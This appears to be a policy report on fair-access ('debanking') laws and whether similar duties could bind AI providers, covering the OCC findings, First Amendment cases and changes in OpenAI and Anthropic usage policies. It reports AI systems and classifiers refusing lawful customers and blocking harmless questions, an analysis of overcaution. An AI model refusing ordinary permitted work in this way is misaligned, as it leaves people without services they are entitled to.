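No one has a reliable figure for how many customers have lost bank accounts on political, religious or business grounds. The best evidence is the OCC's final report of October 2026, for which the agency reviewed nearly 100,000 complaints and about 420,000 pages of bank documents. *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026) summarises its main finding, that between 2020 and September 2025 all nine banks had policies that "may have led" to refusals on those grounds. The OCC acknowledged that it could not work out how many customers lost accounts because of these policies, or the cost.

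The individual cases are more persuasive. *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, 2026) reports that PNC refused a line of credit to a media company in 2021 after staff raised concerns about its conservative owners, whose views one employee called "very contrary to PNC's beliefs/values". JPMorgan Chase repeatedly turned down a conservative retailer, and employees later altered internal records to remove references to its politics. Capital One declined to serve both abortion rights groups and a gun rights organisation. Other cases are weaker, such as that of an anti-immigration nonprofit that applied to TD Bank for a pandemic relief loan. Staff raised concerns about its views, but the group withdrew because it did not qualify.

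The comptroller, Jonathan Gould, called the report "irrefutable evidence" of discrimination. It probably is strong evidence that particular customers were discriminated against, and the altered records at JPMorgan are hard to explain innocently. But the OCC was carrying out an order that had already declared the practice real, and a handful of cases from nine huge banks over more than five years does not show whether political refusals were rare or fairly common. Complaints do not settle this either, because a customer who gets no reason may wrongly blame politics or never suspect it.

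The campaign against debanking also overlooked some causes of account closures. *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* (Berry, 2026) reported in June that more than 20,000 consumers had abruptly lost accounts in recent months. Experts believed that banks were responding to the Trump administration's restrictive immigration policies. If they are right, official pressure was leading banks to close accounts while the administration was attacking them for political closures.

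### The arguments for fair access laws

Knight gives the fullest defence of laws like the 2021 rule in a series of three posts. The first, FinRegRag's *Four Arguments that Might Justify “Fair-Access” Laws (Pt. 1)*, argues that activists and officials use banks to regulate industries that legislatures have chosen to leave legal. A ban on private prisons has to pass a legislature and survive in court, but persuading banks to stop lending to prison companies can have much the same effect without a vote or a hearing. Knight is somewhat unsure how much this argument can justify on its own, because Americans have a right to speak and to own a gun but no recognised right to a coal plant.

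The argument is stronger when the private company's power comes from the state. FinRegRag's *Four Arguments that Might Justify “Fair-Access” Laws (Pt. 2)* lists what banks receive from the public, including protection from new competitors, cheap access to government services and rescue when they fail. In Knight's view, the public provides these benefits so that banks will serve the lawful economy, and a bank that uses its position to reshape that economy misuses those benefits. Gould made the same argument in December 2025, when he told the OCC's audience that debanking was a poor use of a bank's "government-granted charter and market power".

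Knight's third argument is that a fair access law would protect a bank's owners from the people who act for them, much as other corporate law does. Savers bear the risk on most large banks' shares, but asset managers and pension funds often cast the votes. A bank's managers may drop a profitable customer to satisfy those funds, or their own employees, at the savers' expense. This argument is narrower than the one from public privilege, since it gives the customer no claim if the owners approve of the refusal. Knight concedes this and suggests that the law might allow an exception for such refusals.

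Libertarians reply that owners should be free to choose their customers. In 2020 they worried that the OCC's proposal would turn banks into public utilities. Some conservatives also fear that any power they create will pass to a government hostile to them. A rule that protects oil companies from political refusals may also protect them from ordinary commercial pressure. Above all, libertarians expect another bank to take the business if it is profitable.

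Knight answers that the market can fail particular customers even though the United States has thousands of banks. GEO Group, which builds and runs private prisons, needed loans that only large banks could make, and all of its banking partners cut ties under pressure from activists and investors. Knight also describes the market for loans made against expected tax refunds. The FDIC pressed banks to stop offering these loans, every bank in the business left, and no others replaced them, although the loans were legal and profitable. The second case is good evidence against relying on competition, but it involved pressure from a regulator, and the OCC's 2026 rule may be enough to remedy that.

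Banks object on more practical grounds that the law requires them to look for financial crime, so a decision that looks political may be a cautious attempt to comply. The OCC accepts this but warns that compliance can also serve as a pretext. JPMorgan and the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, have supported the retreat from reputation risk, and JPMorgan blames years of regulatory scrutiny for making the industry too cautious. The retreat benefits banks because it reduces their supervisors' power and creates no new duty to customers.

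### When the company is not a bank

An AI company has no bank charter, deposit insurance or account at the central bank, so Knight's argument from public privilege mostly does not apply to it. The argument about managers and owners applies to any company with scattered shareholders, but it is weak where the founders control the votes or where investors knowingly bought into a company with a stated public mission.

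The argument about private regulation can apply to companies without a bank charter, but only if their refusal actually stops a lawful trade. In *Vullo*, the Supreme Court quoted an earlier judge's comparison of cutting off finance to "killing a person by cutting off his oxygen supply". Losing a bank account can come close to that, but losing one AI provider does not unless the other large providers refuse the same customer and an open-weight model is no substitute.

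Knight's argument about boycotts is the one that applies best to AI companies. In the 1970s Arab governments offered business to American banks that would avoid Israeli and Jewish customers, and threatened to withhold it from those that would not. Partly in response, Congress banned discrimination in lending by religion and national origin. Banks could then answer such demands by saying that neither they nor their competitors could lawfully comply. Under a duty to serve, an AI company could give the same answer if its staff or largest customers campaigned for it to drop gun shops, whether or not it had received anything from the state.

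However, enforcement would be harder than in banking. The OCC learned about the altered records at JPMorgan because it supervises national banks and can demand their internal documents. No American agency supervises model providers so closely. Unless a new law created one, a gun shop that was refused service would have to sue and prove the provider's motive, under a contract the provider wrote.

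## Free speech limits on access laws, 2021 to 2026

If a gun shop sued an AI company under a new access law, the company would probably argue that the law is unconstitutional. The First Amendment stops American governments from silencing people and companies or forcing them to speak. Social media companies have made this argument since 2021 against two state laws that resemble some of the rules now proposed for AI.

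### The Texas and Florida laws

Texas's law, HB 20, applies to social media platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States. It forbids them to block, ban or restrict users because of their viewpoint. *NetChoice v. Paxton*, by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, notes that the statute does not define "viewpoint". This rule also covers views that users express elsewhere. Platforms may still remove unlawful posts and some threats of violence. Under a separate part of the law, a platform that removes a post must notify the user, explain why and offer an appeal (Texas Tribune, 2024). The state's attorney general can sue platforms that disobey.

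Florida's law, SB 7072, forbids platforms to "willfully" deplatform candidates for office in the state, with large daily fines for violations, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *NetChoice v. Moody*. The law also gives news organisations special protection and requires platforms to apply their own standards consistently and explain each removal.

Two trade associations, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), sued Florida and Texas, and the appeals courts disagreed. The Eleventh Circuit blocked most of Florida's law because it thought platforms were exercising editorial judgement. The Fifth Circuit sided with Texas. It compared platforms to "indispensable conduits for transporting information" and did not consider their removal of posts protected speech, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *NetChoice LLC v.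 Paxton*.

### What the Supreme Court decided in *Moody*

In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court sent both cases back without deciding whether either law was valid. All nine justices agreed on that result. The trade associations had brought facial challenges, asking the courts to strike the laws down entirely, not just as applied to one company. A court hearing such a challenge has to work out everything the law covers and weigh the unconstitutional applications against the legitimate ones, which neither appeals court had done. The parties had argued mostly about Facebook's and YouTube's main feeds, although the Texas law might also reach services such as Gmail, Etsy and Uber.

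Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion went beyond that holding to stop the Fifth Circuit from repeating what the majority considered a serious error. Kagan wrote that a platform makes expressive choices when it selects and orders other people's posts under its own standards, and that a state may not override those choices to advance "its own vision of ideological balance". Five justices joined the part that applied this to the main feeds. Justice Samuel Alito and two others regarded it as nonbinding commentary. Goldman (2024) calls the opinion "a rousing celebration of the First Amendment online" but predicts that the final outcome will take years.

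The majority left open the case of an algorithm that responds only to users' behaviour and applies none of the company's own standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, concurring, raised a case much closer to AI refusals, in which a platform's owners tell a language model to remove "hateful" posts and leave it to identify them. She was unsure whether a human being with constitutional rights would count as having made the resulting choices.

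### The cases since 2024

Florida used that doubt to argue that the First Amendment does not apply, because algorithms now choose most of what users see. In June 2026, Judge Robert Hinkle of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida rejected this argument in his *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026). He reasoned that people write the standards, build them into the algorithms and keep a great deal of material off the platforms, and that the First Amendment applies to such "mixed curation". He thought the technology could still affect how much regulation a court should allow. A platform that mostly shows whatever keeps people watching might have to accept rules that would be unconstitutional elsewhere.

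The trade associations did not win either, because they had not shown that the law was invalid across everything it covers. Hinkle sent the case to trial, and both sides still observe the earlier injunction.

Hinkle thought the requirement that platforms apply their standards consistently was probably too vague, at least for some of them, because "consistency is often in the eye of the beholder" and the penalties were severe. A rule that AI providers must treat similarly situated customers alike would face the same objection wherever it covered what a model writes. A rule covering only price and speed would be safer, because a regulator can measure both.

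The Texas case is further behind. The Fifth Circuit sent it back to the trial court in November 2024 to gather facts about how platforms moderate posts. In August 2025, the two sides were still preparing arguments about what the law covers, according to CCIA's *Litigation to Protect Online Speech*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in July 2026.

States have done better with laws meant to protect children. In August 2026 Edward Davila, a federal judge in California, refused to block the state's limits on personalised feeds (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticises the ruling for protecting a platform's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it. In October the Eleventh Circuit let Florida enforce a law banning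 social media accounts for children under 14. The court thought the law probably affected speech "in a content-neutral manner", according to The Free Speech Center's *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law* (2026). An AI access law would likewise have better prospects if it applied regardless of what the customer wanted to say.

### Compelled expression and compelled service

HB 20 and SB 7072 require platforms to carry posts that other people wrote. A duty to serve AI customers might require a company's own product to write the content. The closest precedent is *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023). Lorie Smith, a Colorado designer, wanted to sell wedding websites, but not for same-sex weddings. Colorado's public accommodations law prohibits discrimination based on sexual orientation.

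The Supreme Court ruled for Smith by six votes to three. Colorado had conceded that she would gladly work for gay clients on other projects, and that each website would be an original, customised piece of expression. The majority held that, on those facts, the state would be forcing her to create a message she did not believe. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, argued that a designer who refused every same-sex couple a wedding website was refusing the customers themselves, whatever words they wanted on it.

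*Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) favours access laws. FAIR was an association of law schools that objected to the military's exclusion of openly gay people and wanted to keep its recruiters off campus. Congress threatened to withhold federal money from universities that denied military recruiters the access they gave other employers. The Court unanimously upheld the law, reasoning that it regulated the schools' conduct and left them free to criticise the military. The schools had to send emails and post notices for the recruiters only because they did so for other employers, and the Court treated this speech as incidental to the regulation of conduct. It also found that excluding a recruiter conveys very little by itself, because someone who saw an interview off campus could not tell whether the school disapproved of the military or had no rooms available.

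Davis Wright Tremaine's *SCOTUS Moody Ruling a Win for Online Platforms* (2024) explains that the *Moody* majority kept the two lines of cases separate because neither the law schools nor the shopping mall that had to admit leafleters was engaged in expressive activity of its own.

A law compels service if a company can comply by selling a customer what it already sells to others. It compels expression if the company has to create, alter or present a message that it would refuse to anyone. One way to tell them apart is to check whether the provider would fulfil the same request for a different customer. A provider that lets its model draw up a stock list for a hardware shop but not the same list for a gun shop is objecting to the customer, while one that won't let its model write a rifle advertisement for anybody is objecting to the text.

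### Which AI refusals are the provider's own expression

Courts do not yet seem to have applied these precedents to an AI company's refusal to serve a customer, so predictions must rely on analogy.

Closing an account is the provider decision that a court is least likely to treat as expression. When a provider cuts off a gun shop, outsiders can't tell whether the company dislikes guns or the shop stopped paying. The provider could also keep the account open and still publish a statement against guns. *Moody* helps the provider less than it first appears to, because a platform that bans a user is shaping a feed that other people read, while a stock list the model writes for a gun shop goes only to the shop.

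The provider's best reply is that an account differs from an interview room because everything the customer buys through it is text composed by the provider's model. This objection is strong against a law that also makes the model fulfil every lawful request, but weak against one that requires only the account and lets the model decline particular texts. Smith proposed to treat her gay clients in roughly this way.

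Whether the First Amendment protects a provider's ban on an industry could depend on what the clause forbids. A rule against serving firearms dealers excludes them even when they want help with payroll, much like the law schools' rule against recruiters. A rule against promoting firearms resembles the standards that *Moody* protected, because it applies to every user and concerns only content. Providers could easily rewrite the first kind of clause as the second, so a court would need to check whether a gun shop can get help with its stock list in practice.

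The provider might also argue that its usage policy is a public statement of its values. It may well be, and the First Amendment protects the statement itself, but the Court in *FAIR* refused to let a party turn conduct into speech just by talking about it. In March 2026 a federal judge blocked a government measure that appeared to punish Anthropic for its public stance (Brown, 2026, *Government Actions Against Anthropic Are 'Classic First Amendment Retaliation'*). That ruling does not mean that every refusal made under a company's stated values is also speech.

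The provider has its strongest claim when the law would make its model write something persuasive, such as a gun shop's rifle advertisement or a campaign speech. It wouldn't matter much that readers would attribute the advertisement to the shop, because the *Moody* majority said that protection doesn't depend on the risk that readers will mistake whose speech it is. The harder problem for the provider is that Smith, the web designer in *303 Creative*, would have designed each website herself, whereas nobody at an AI company reads the shop's request.

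Hinkle's reasoning about platforms suggests an answer, that people decide how the model should behave and train it accordingly. This answer fits a refusal that follows from a written rule about weapons, but it fits a mistake poorly. When a biology classifier blocks a harmless question, the company has no opinion about the question, so a duty to correct the error would hardly make it say something it disagrees with.

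Routine text is the most uncertain case. A court might treat a stock list as incidental to the service, like the law schools' emails. But the Supreme Court has sometimes protected speakers from having to state plain facts, and Colorado's concession in *303 Creative* meant that the justices did not have to decide which commercial products count as expressive. Slower service and higher prices are easier cases, because the provider can correct them without changing what the model writes.

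A court can uphold a law even after finding that it compels expression. In 1997 the Supreme Court accepted that choosing channels is expressive but still let Congress make cable companies carry local television stations, because the aim was to preserve free local broadcasting and not to favour any view. That precedent could support a rule to protect competition among AI companies' customers, but not one meant to correct political bias. What legislators say about their aims can count against a law. Hinkle thought the governor's signing statement and legislators' remarks showed "rather clearly" that Florida's law was based on viewpoint.

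Procedural duties raise a separate problem because giving reasons is also speech. In 2022 the Eleventh Circuit would have let Florida require platforms to publish their standards, but not to explain each removal. The Fifth Circuit declined to block Texas's version of the explanation rule. The Supreme Court set aside both decisions, leaving the question open.

xAI has brought a similar challenge against a California law that requires AI companies to publish information about their training data, claiming that the law compels speech. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a judge refused to block the law in March 2026 but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, and the case is on appeal. A duty to publish a usage policy would probably survive a similar challenge, but a duty to explain every refusal is much less likely to, given how many requests a popular model handles.

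### Whether a model's output is speech at all

The provider's claim to be speaking depends on a model's output being speech, which the courts have not settled either. The first ruling came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother had sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to its chatbot, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims, but Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech", in part because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech, Legal Newsline reported.

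According to The Free Speech Center, Conway limited her statement in *Garcia* about whether model output is speech to "this stage" of the case, and ruled that the company could assert its users' right to receive what the chatbots produced. People sometimes cite the case as holding that model output is not speech, but she did not go that far. Lyons (2026) notes in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the case then settled, so no higher court reviewed her ruling.

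The 2026 cases have added only hints about free speech limits. Minnesota banned AI tools that generate realistic fake nude images of identifiable people, and xAI challenged the ban as a restriction on speech. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a district judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue, and did not discuss whether the company was likely to win. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that the Eighth Circuit suspended the law on October 2. Appeals courts normally consider the strength of a challenge before suspending a law, so the judges may have some sympathy for xAI's argument, but the order doesn't decide the case.

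In another pending case, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman who killed her husband at Florida State University. She disputes OpenAI's First Amendment defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Those who think the First Amendment protects AI output usually start with users' rights. At a September panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Corbin Barthold of NetChoice compared a language model to a video camera, a tool for speech that need not be a person. He pointed out that Americans have a right to read Aristotle, although Aristotle has no First Amendment rights. He deliberately put AI companies' own rights last. These rest on the choices made in designing a model, including whether it has a sense of humour and how firmly it corrects the user. The legal scholars Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson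 had made a similar case in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), drawing on the rights of both users and developers.

Others argue that AI output is not speech because it has no speaker. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), law professor Peter Salib argues that no one with First Amendment rights is communicating when a model produces text, because the developer does not intend any particular answer and often could not predict it. The plaintiff's lawyers in *Garcia* made the same point by citing an old case in which the owners of a talking cat claimed that a city was infringing the cat's freedom of speech. The judges doubted that a cat had any such right. Character Technologies called the comparison "misplaced", according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit Analyzes First Amendment Protection for AI Chatbots in Civil Case*.

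Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center took a middle position at the September panel. She said that some of what developers do to create a chatbot is expressive but much of it is not, and that the difficulty is telling the two apart. This seems right, and it fits the requirement in *Moody* that courts look at each use of a law separately.

For an access law, whose speech right is at stake matters more than whether AI output is speech. Most arguments for protecting AI output rest on the user's right to receive information or to use a tool for speaking. A gun shop could not use those rights against a private provider. A provider also could not sensibly use them to justify turning the shop away, because an access law gives users more speech. Only the developer's own expressive choices could support a constitutional right to refuse. A court could therefore strike down a state's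 ban on certain chatbot answers and still uphold a law requiring providers to open accounts for gun shops.

A company that claims its model's output as its own speech may also find it harder to deny responsibility for the harm that output causes. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, argues that even with constitutional protection, liability would still be possible for content that falls outside the First Amendment.

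### Outside the United States

Most other democracies give businesses a weaker constitutional right to refuse service. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises a freedom to conduct a business, but only in accordance with EU and national law. The EU's Court of Justice has let legislatures restrict that freedom in many ways for public purposes. Under the Digital Services Act of 2022, online platforms that remove a post or suspend an account must give the user reasons, much as Florida tried to require. A European rule that made AI providers justify excluding an industry would have to be proportionate, but it would not face the near-prohibition American courts apply to compelled speech.

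European courts still protect people from having to express a view. In *Lee v Ashers Baking Company* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that a bakery in Northern Ireland could refuse to ice the words "Support Gay Marriage" on a cake. The bakers would have refused that message to anyone, and the court said the bakers could not have refused a cake to a customer for being gay. A British court might well treat a declined advertisement as an American court would, but Parliament has far more freedom than Congress to decide which customers a provider must accept.

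## Whom AI usage policies have excluded since 2020

Several lawful trades that OpenAI and Anthropic once excluded can now use their models, although no fair access duty required either company to change its policy. OpenAI's changelog lists revisions to its usage policy since February 2021, and Anthropic keeps some of its old policies online, so readers can follow a particular ban from one version to the next. The written rules that apply to the gun shop have also changed, though practice may not have.

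### OpenAI's first bans

Until October 2022, developers had to submit products built on OpenAI's models and wait for approval, according to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026). The next month, OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their products and relied instead on monitoring for violations.

The rules from that period named whole industries. *Questions on Usage Guidelines*, a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, quotes a list of "disallowed applications" that includes payday lending, gambling, multi-level marketing, weapons development and warfare alongside cybercrime and spam. The post is undated, but OpenAI called its rules "Usage guidelines" only between November 2021 and February 2023.

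In November 2021 OpenAI (2021) also barred sexual content and anything meant for political campaigning. It said it barred sexual content because its system could not yet "reliably discern harmful from acceptable use", and that it intended to allow acceptable uses in some categories as the system improved. By February 2023, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) had widened the ban to cover "Adult content, adult industries, and dating apps". Read literally, that excluded a dating company that only wanted help with its bookkeeping, and the difficulty of filtering explicit text can't explain that exclusion.

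Payday lenders, adult entertainment and political campaigns were also on the OCC's list of customers that large banks restricted, but the AI companies did not copy the banks' limits on fossil fuels or private prisons.

### Klyman's comparison of 30 developers

Klyman's survey of these policies is the broadest, covering 30 developers as of April 2024. Klyman looked for binding restrictions in each developer's terms of service, then in the licence of its main model, then in any separate document that the terms or licence made binding. Klyman then read every policy line by line and listed each prohibited use, merging two only if their wording was nearly identical. This produced 127 categories of prohibited use and a grid showing which developers banned each one.

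All 30 policies banned illegal content, but they otherwise varied widely. Anthropic's listed 69 prohibited uses and OpenAI's 46, while the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute, an Emirati developer, listed six. Developers of open-weight models banned slightly more uses on average than companies that don't release their weights. One of Klyman's explanations is that open developers often can't enforce a ban against individual users, so adding one has little downside for them.

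Misinformation and harassment were the most commonly banned subjects, each named in 26 policies. Nine policies banned political content such as campaigning and lobbying, and seven banned weapons content. All nine developers that banned political content were start-ups, and Amazon, Google and Meta had no such ban. Google's policy did not name weapons either, though it prohibited "tracking or monitoring people without their consent". In April 2024, a political consultant barred by both OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore have used Google's models without breaking the company's published rules.

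Klyman notes that more developers banned misinformation than child sexual abuse material, which 21 policies named, and suggests that some companies may respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. The comparison is weak evidence for this. Child sexual abuse material is illegal nearly everywhere, so the general ban on unlawful content already covers it, whereas most misinformation is legal and a company has to name it to forbid it. The number of clauses in a policy is also weak evidence of how many customers it excludes, since six broad clauses may exclude more than 69 narrow ones.

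The differences also complicate enforcement for cloud companies that resell several developers' models. Anthropic's policy agreed with those of the other developers sold through Amazon's cloud on fewer than 60% of the categories, so Amazon would have to enforce several quite different sets of rules. Klyman found little evidence that resellers had tried to enforce developers' policies.

### How particular bans changed

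Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), *Usage Policy* (2024) and current *Usage Policy* can be compared with OpenAI's early and current rules. *Anthropic API usage policy*, from the policy tracker ConductAtlas, dates Anthropic's current text to November 12, 2026. OpenAI's current rules took effect eight days later.

| Subject | OpenAI, 2021–23 | OpenAI, Nov 2026 | Anthropic, Sept 2023 | Anthropic, June 2024 | Anthropic, Nov 2026 |
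|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payday lending | Banned | Not named | Not named | Banned | "Predatory lending" banned |
| Gambling | Banned | Real-money gambling banned | Sports betting banned | Not named | Not named |
| Adult content | Banned | No general ban | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Weapons | Development banned | Development, procurement and use banned | Design, marketing, distribution and use banned | Production, design, marketing and distribution banned | Design and production banned; sale banned if illegal |
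| Political campaigning | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned | Deceptive methods banned |
| Military use | Banned | National security uses need approval | Battlefield management banned | Battlefield management banned, with exceptions possible by contract | Battlefield management banned, with exceptions possible by contract |
| Misinformation | Disinformation banned | Deceit and election interference banned | Disinformation campaigns banned | Misleading information banned | Misleading information banned |

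OpenAI's current list no longer mentions payday lending. Anthropic had no ban on it in 2023, but in June 2024 it forbade customers to promote payday loans, title loans (which are secured by the borrower's car) and similar costly short-term credit that exploits "vulnerable individuals". Its current policy drops the product names and forbids "predatory lending" among other abusive practices. A licensed payday lender can now argue that its loans are not predatory, which it could hardly have done when the policy named its product. But "predatory" has no fixed definition, and Anthropic decides what it means.

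AI providers differ on gambling. OpenAI still forbids real-money gambling, in the same list as terrorism and self-harm. Anthropic told users in 2023 not to "gamble or bet on sports" but had removed the line by June 2024. Some smaller providers still ban gambling alongside payday lending. Writer, which sells AI writing tools to businesses, bars customers in its *Acceptable use policy* from facilitating "gambling and/or payday lending".

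OpenAI has loosened its rules on adult content, but Anthropic has not. OpenAI's current policy prohibits sexual violence, intimate content made without consent, and anything sexual involving minors, but it does not ban sexual material in general or mention dating apps. The changelog does not record when OpenAI removed its earlier bans on these. The model may still decline to write erotica for a publisher, and OpenAI's *Commerce policies* (2026) exclude pornography and gambling from the company's shopping features. All three versions of Anthropic's policy forbid explicit sexual content.

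Anthropic explained the rewrite of its political rules more fully than any other change. The June 2024 version forbade users to "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position", which would have covered an ordinary letter to the editor. In August 2025 Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced a narrower rule aimed at deception, disruption of democratic processes, and the targeting of voters. Users had complained that the blanket ban hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. The current policy forbids, for example, fake endorsements and automated calls to voters that hide their artificial origin. The published rules therefore allow a campaign to draft a speech with Anthropic's models, while OpenAI still prohibits "political campaigning" and "lobbying" without qualification.

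OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their rules on false information less than the new labels suggest. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), which reprints parts of both companies' earlier policies, lists "disinformation" among the uses OpenAI then prohibited. OpenAI's current policy doesn't use the word and relies instead on bans on deceit, impersonation and election interference. Anthropic changed a heading from "Misinformation" to "Disinformation", which usually implies intent, but the text beneath still covers "false or misleading information related to medical, health, or science issues". The new heading therefore doesn't protect a supplement seller or a doctor with an unorthodox view.

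### Weapons, the military and the gun shop

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as activities with a high risk of physical harm. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that the rewritten policy kept a rule against using the service to "develop or use weapons" but dropped the reference to the military. OpenAI first said it wanted clearer, more universal principles. A spokesman then added that the company wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the update would allow "the ability to have these discussions".

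The second explanation is more convincing because the old wording was already clear. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, told The Intercept that the new policy put legality ahead of safety. The practical effect is harder to judge because OpenAI had declined the year before to say whether it would enforce the ban.

OpenAI has since restored some of that control. Its current policy forbids national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses "without our review and approval", and allows exceptions for particular partners on written terms. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes this as bringing existing principles into the policy. Military customers, once prohibited outright, now need case-by-case approval. Anthropic has arrived at a similar policy. It has prohibited battlefield management since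 2023, and since June 2024 at the latest its policy has let it tailor restrictions in contracts with some government customers.

A gun shop has no such contract and must follow the published policies. Anthropic's 2023 and 2024 policies barred customers from using its models to market or distribute weapons. This clearly ruled out the rifle advertisement and may have ruled out stock control for rifles. The current policy forbids selling weapons only where the sale is illegal or evades licensing and export rules, so a licensed retailer can apparently use the models for its advertisement. OpenAI's current ban on weapons "procurement" is less clear. A shop that orders rifles from a wholesaler is procuring weapons in the ordinary sense, though OpenAI may have meant people arming themselves for an attack.

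Anthropic's policy now also states that its rules do not "categorically prohibit" any industry or type of business from using its models, as long as the customer follows the rest of the policy. This assurance is useful to the retailer but much less so to a rifle manufacturer, which can use the models for payroll but not for its main business, because the policy still forbids using them to design, produce or test weapons. Anthropic could therefore comply with a law against discriminating against customers because of their industry without changing its weapons rule.

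### Which bans moved, and why

Bans on conduct that is already illegal have hardly changed. Every version in the table forbids fraud, malicious software and sexual material involving children, and few of the disputes about lawful customers involve these bans.

The companies have mostly made their bans on physically dangerous uses more detailed. Anthropic's policy had one line on weapons in 2023 and now has six, including lines on arming drones and making biological agents more transmissible. Dropping the limit on lawful marketing fits this focus on physical danger, since an advertisement for a rifle adds little to anyone's ability to make or use one, but OpenAI's removal of its military ban does not. The policy presented that ban as a safety rule, but it also reflected a view about whom the company should work for. People who agree that warfare is dangerous still disagree about whether an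 AI company should help their own country's army.

Bans based on contested moral or political judgements have changed most, usually by becoming less strict. OpenAI has dropped payday lenders and dating apps from its list of exclusions, and Anthropic has dropped sports bettors and most campaigners from its own. But Anthropic added a ban on payday lending in 2024, and OpenAI still bans campaigning. Moral bans can also be hard to distinguish from legal ones. Gambling and payday lending are legal in some places and illegal in others, so a company selling worldwide may ban them to avoid checking every customer's licence, even if it doesn't disapprove of either.

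New evidence about harm explains few of these changes. When Anthropic relaxed its political rules, it said that the risks of AI-generated content to democracy were "still prominent", but it had learned from customers how much useful work the old rules blocked. OpenAI came closest to tying a ban to evidence in 2021, when it promised to revisit adult content as its filters improved. It has since dropped the general ban, perhaps because its filters improved, but demand from paying adults would also have been a reason to drop it.

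Governments influenced these policies mainly as customers, and OpenAI's spokesman said as much about the military ban in 2024. Legal requirements shaped policies more visibly in China, where Baidu and DeepSeek banned content "subverting state power" in wording that Klyman traced to official safety requirements. Anthropic's sentence about not excluding industries appeared within weeks of the OCC's October 2026 report on banks. It reads as if Anthropic expected to face the same questions as the banks, though the timing alone proves little.

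This history gives some support to people who think competition will correct unreasonable exclusions, because providers changed their rules without a statute after customers complained or governments offered work. It offers less reassurance to customers with little money or few allies. The complaints that led Anthropic to change its rules came from people doing policy research and political writing, a more sympathetic group than payday lenders. Providers can also change their policies at any time, so an industry readmitted last month could be excluded again.

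### How companies enforce their policies

Most enforcement starts with software. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says the company runs several classifiers at once during a conversation, each designed to detect one type of violation. The classifiers are versions of its Claude model, instructed or specially trained for the job. A separate system compares uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user, slow or limit the service, or suspend or close the account. Under its policy, triggering an automatic block does not in itself mean that the user has broken a rule.

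Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* gives three grounds for banning an account: repeated violations of the usage policy, signing up from an unsupported location, and breaches of the terms of service. The user can appeal through a form, but only after logging in with the banned account. A gun shop whose stock-control software runs on Claude is bound by the usage policy as an end user but has no Anthropic account to log in with, so any appeal would be up to the software maker. OpenAI added an appeal route for suspended accounts in November 2023, according to *OpenAI tightens security and adds appeal mechanism for suspended accounts* (Bai, 2023). In its current policy, OpenAI promises to "work to make things right" after a mistake.

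AI developers used to publish little about how they enforced their usage policies. Only three of the ten leading developers in the 2023 index that Klyman cites disclosed how they did so, and fewer still gave users reasons for enforcement decisions. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable use policies to regulators and to companies that build on the models, but it doesn't require developers to enforce them. Anthropic now goes beyond the Act's disclosure requirements by publishing enforcement totals every six months.

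Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 and received 36,000 appeals, of which 1,500 succeeded, according to its *Platform Security* (2025). That report's successor, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), lists 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals for the first half of 2025. The January 2026 edition lists 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025. Bans rose to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, when 398,000 people appealed and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, according to the July 2026 edition.

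The share of appeals that succeed has also risen, from about 4% in late 2024 to nearly 11% in early 2026. It was about 3% in late 2025, according to figures that No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost their accounts, took from Anthropic's page. The totals don't show why the share rose. A much larger wave of bans may have caught more innocent users, or Anthropic's reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes.

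Anthropic's figures don't show an error rate either. The 42,000 reversals are less than 0.4% of the bans in that period, but only about one banned account in 29 led to an appeal. Spammers who open thousands of accounts rarely appeal, and an honest user may give up and go elsewhere. The headline figures also combine every ground for a ban, so someone who signed up from a country Anthropic doesn't serve counts the same as a retailer whose advertising copy a classifier flagged. An outsider can't tell whether Anthropic closed ten accounts belonging to lawful but unpopular businesses or ten thousand. The OCC had the same trouble counting politically motivated account closures at banks, even though it could read the banks' files.

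### Refusing a company because of its owner

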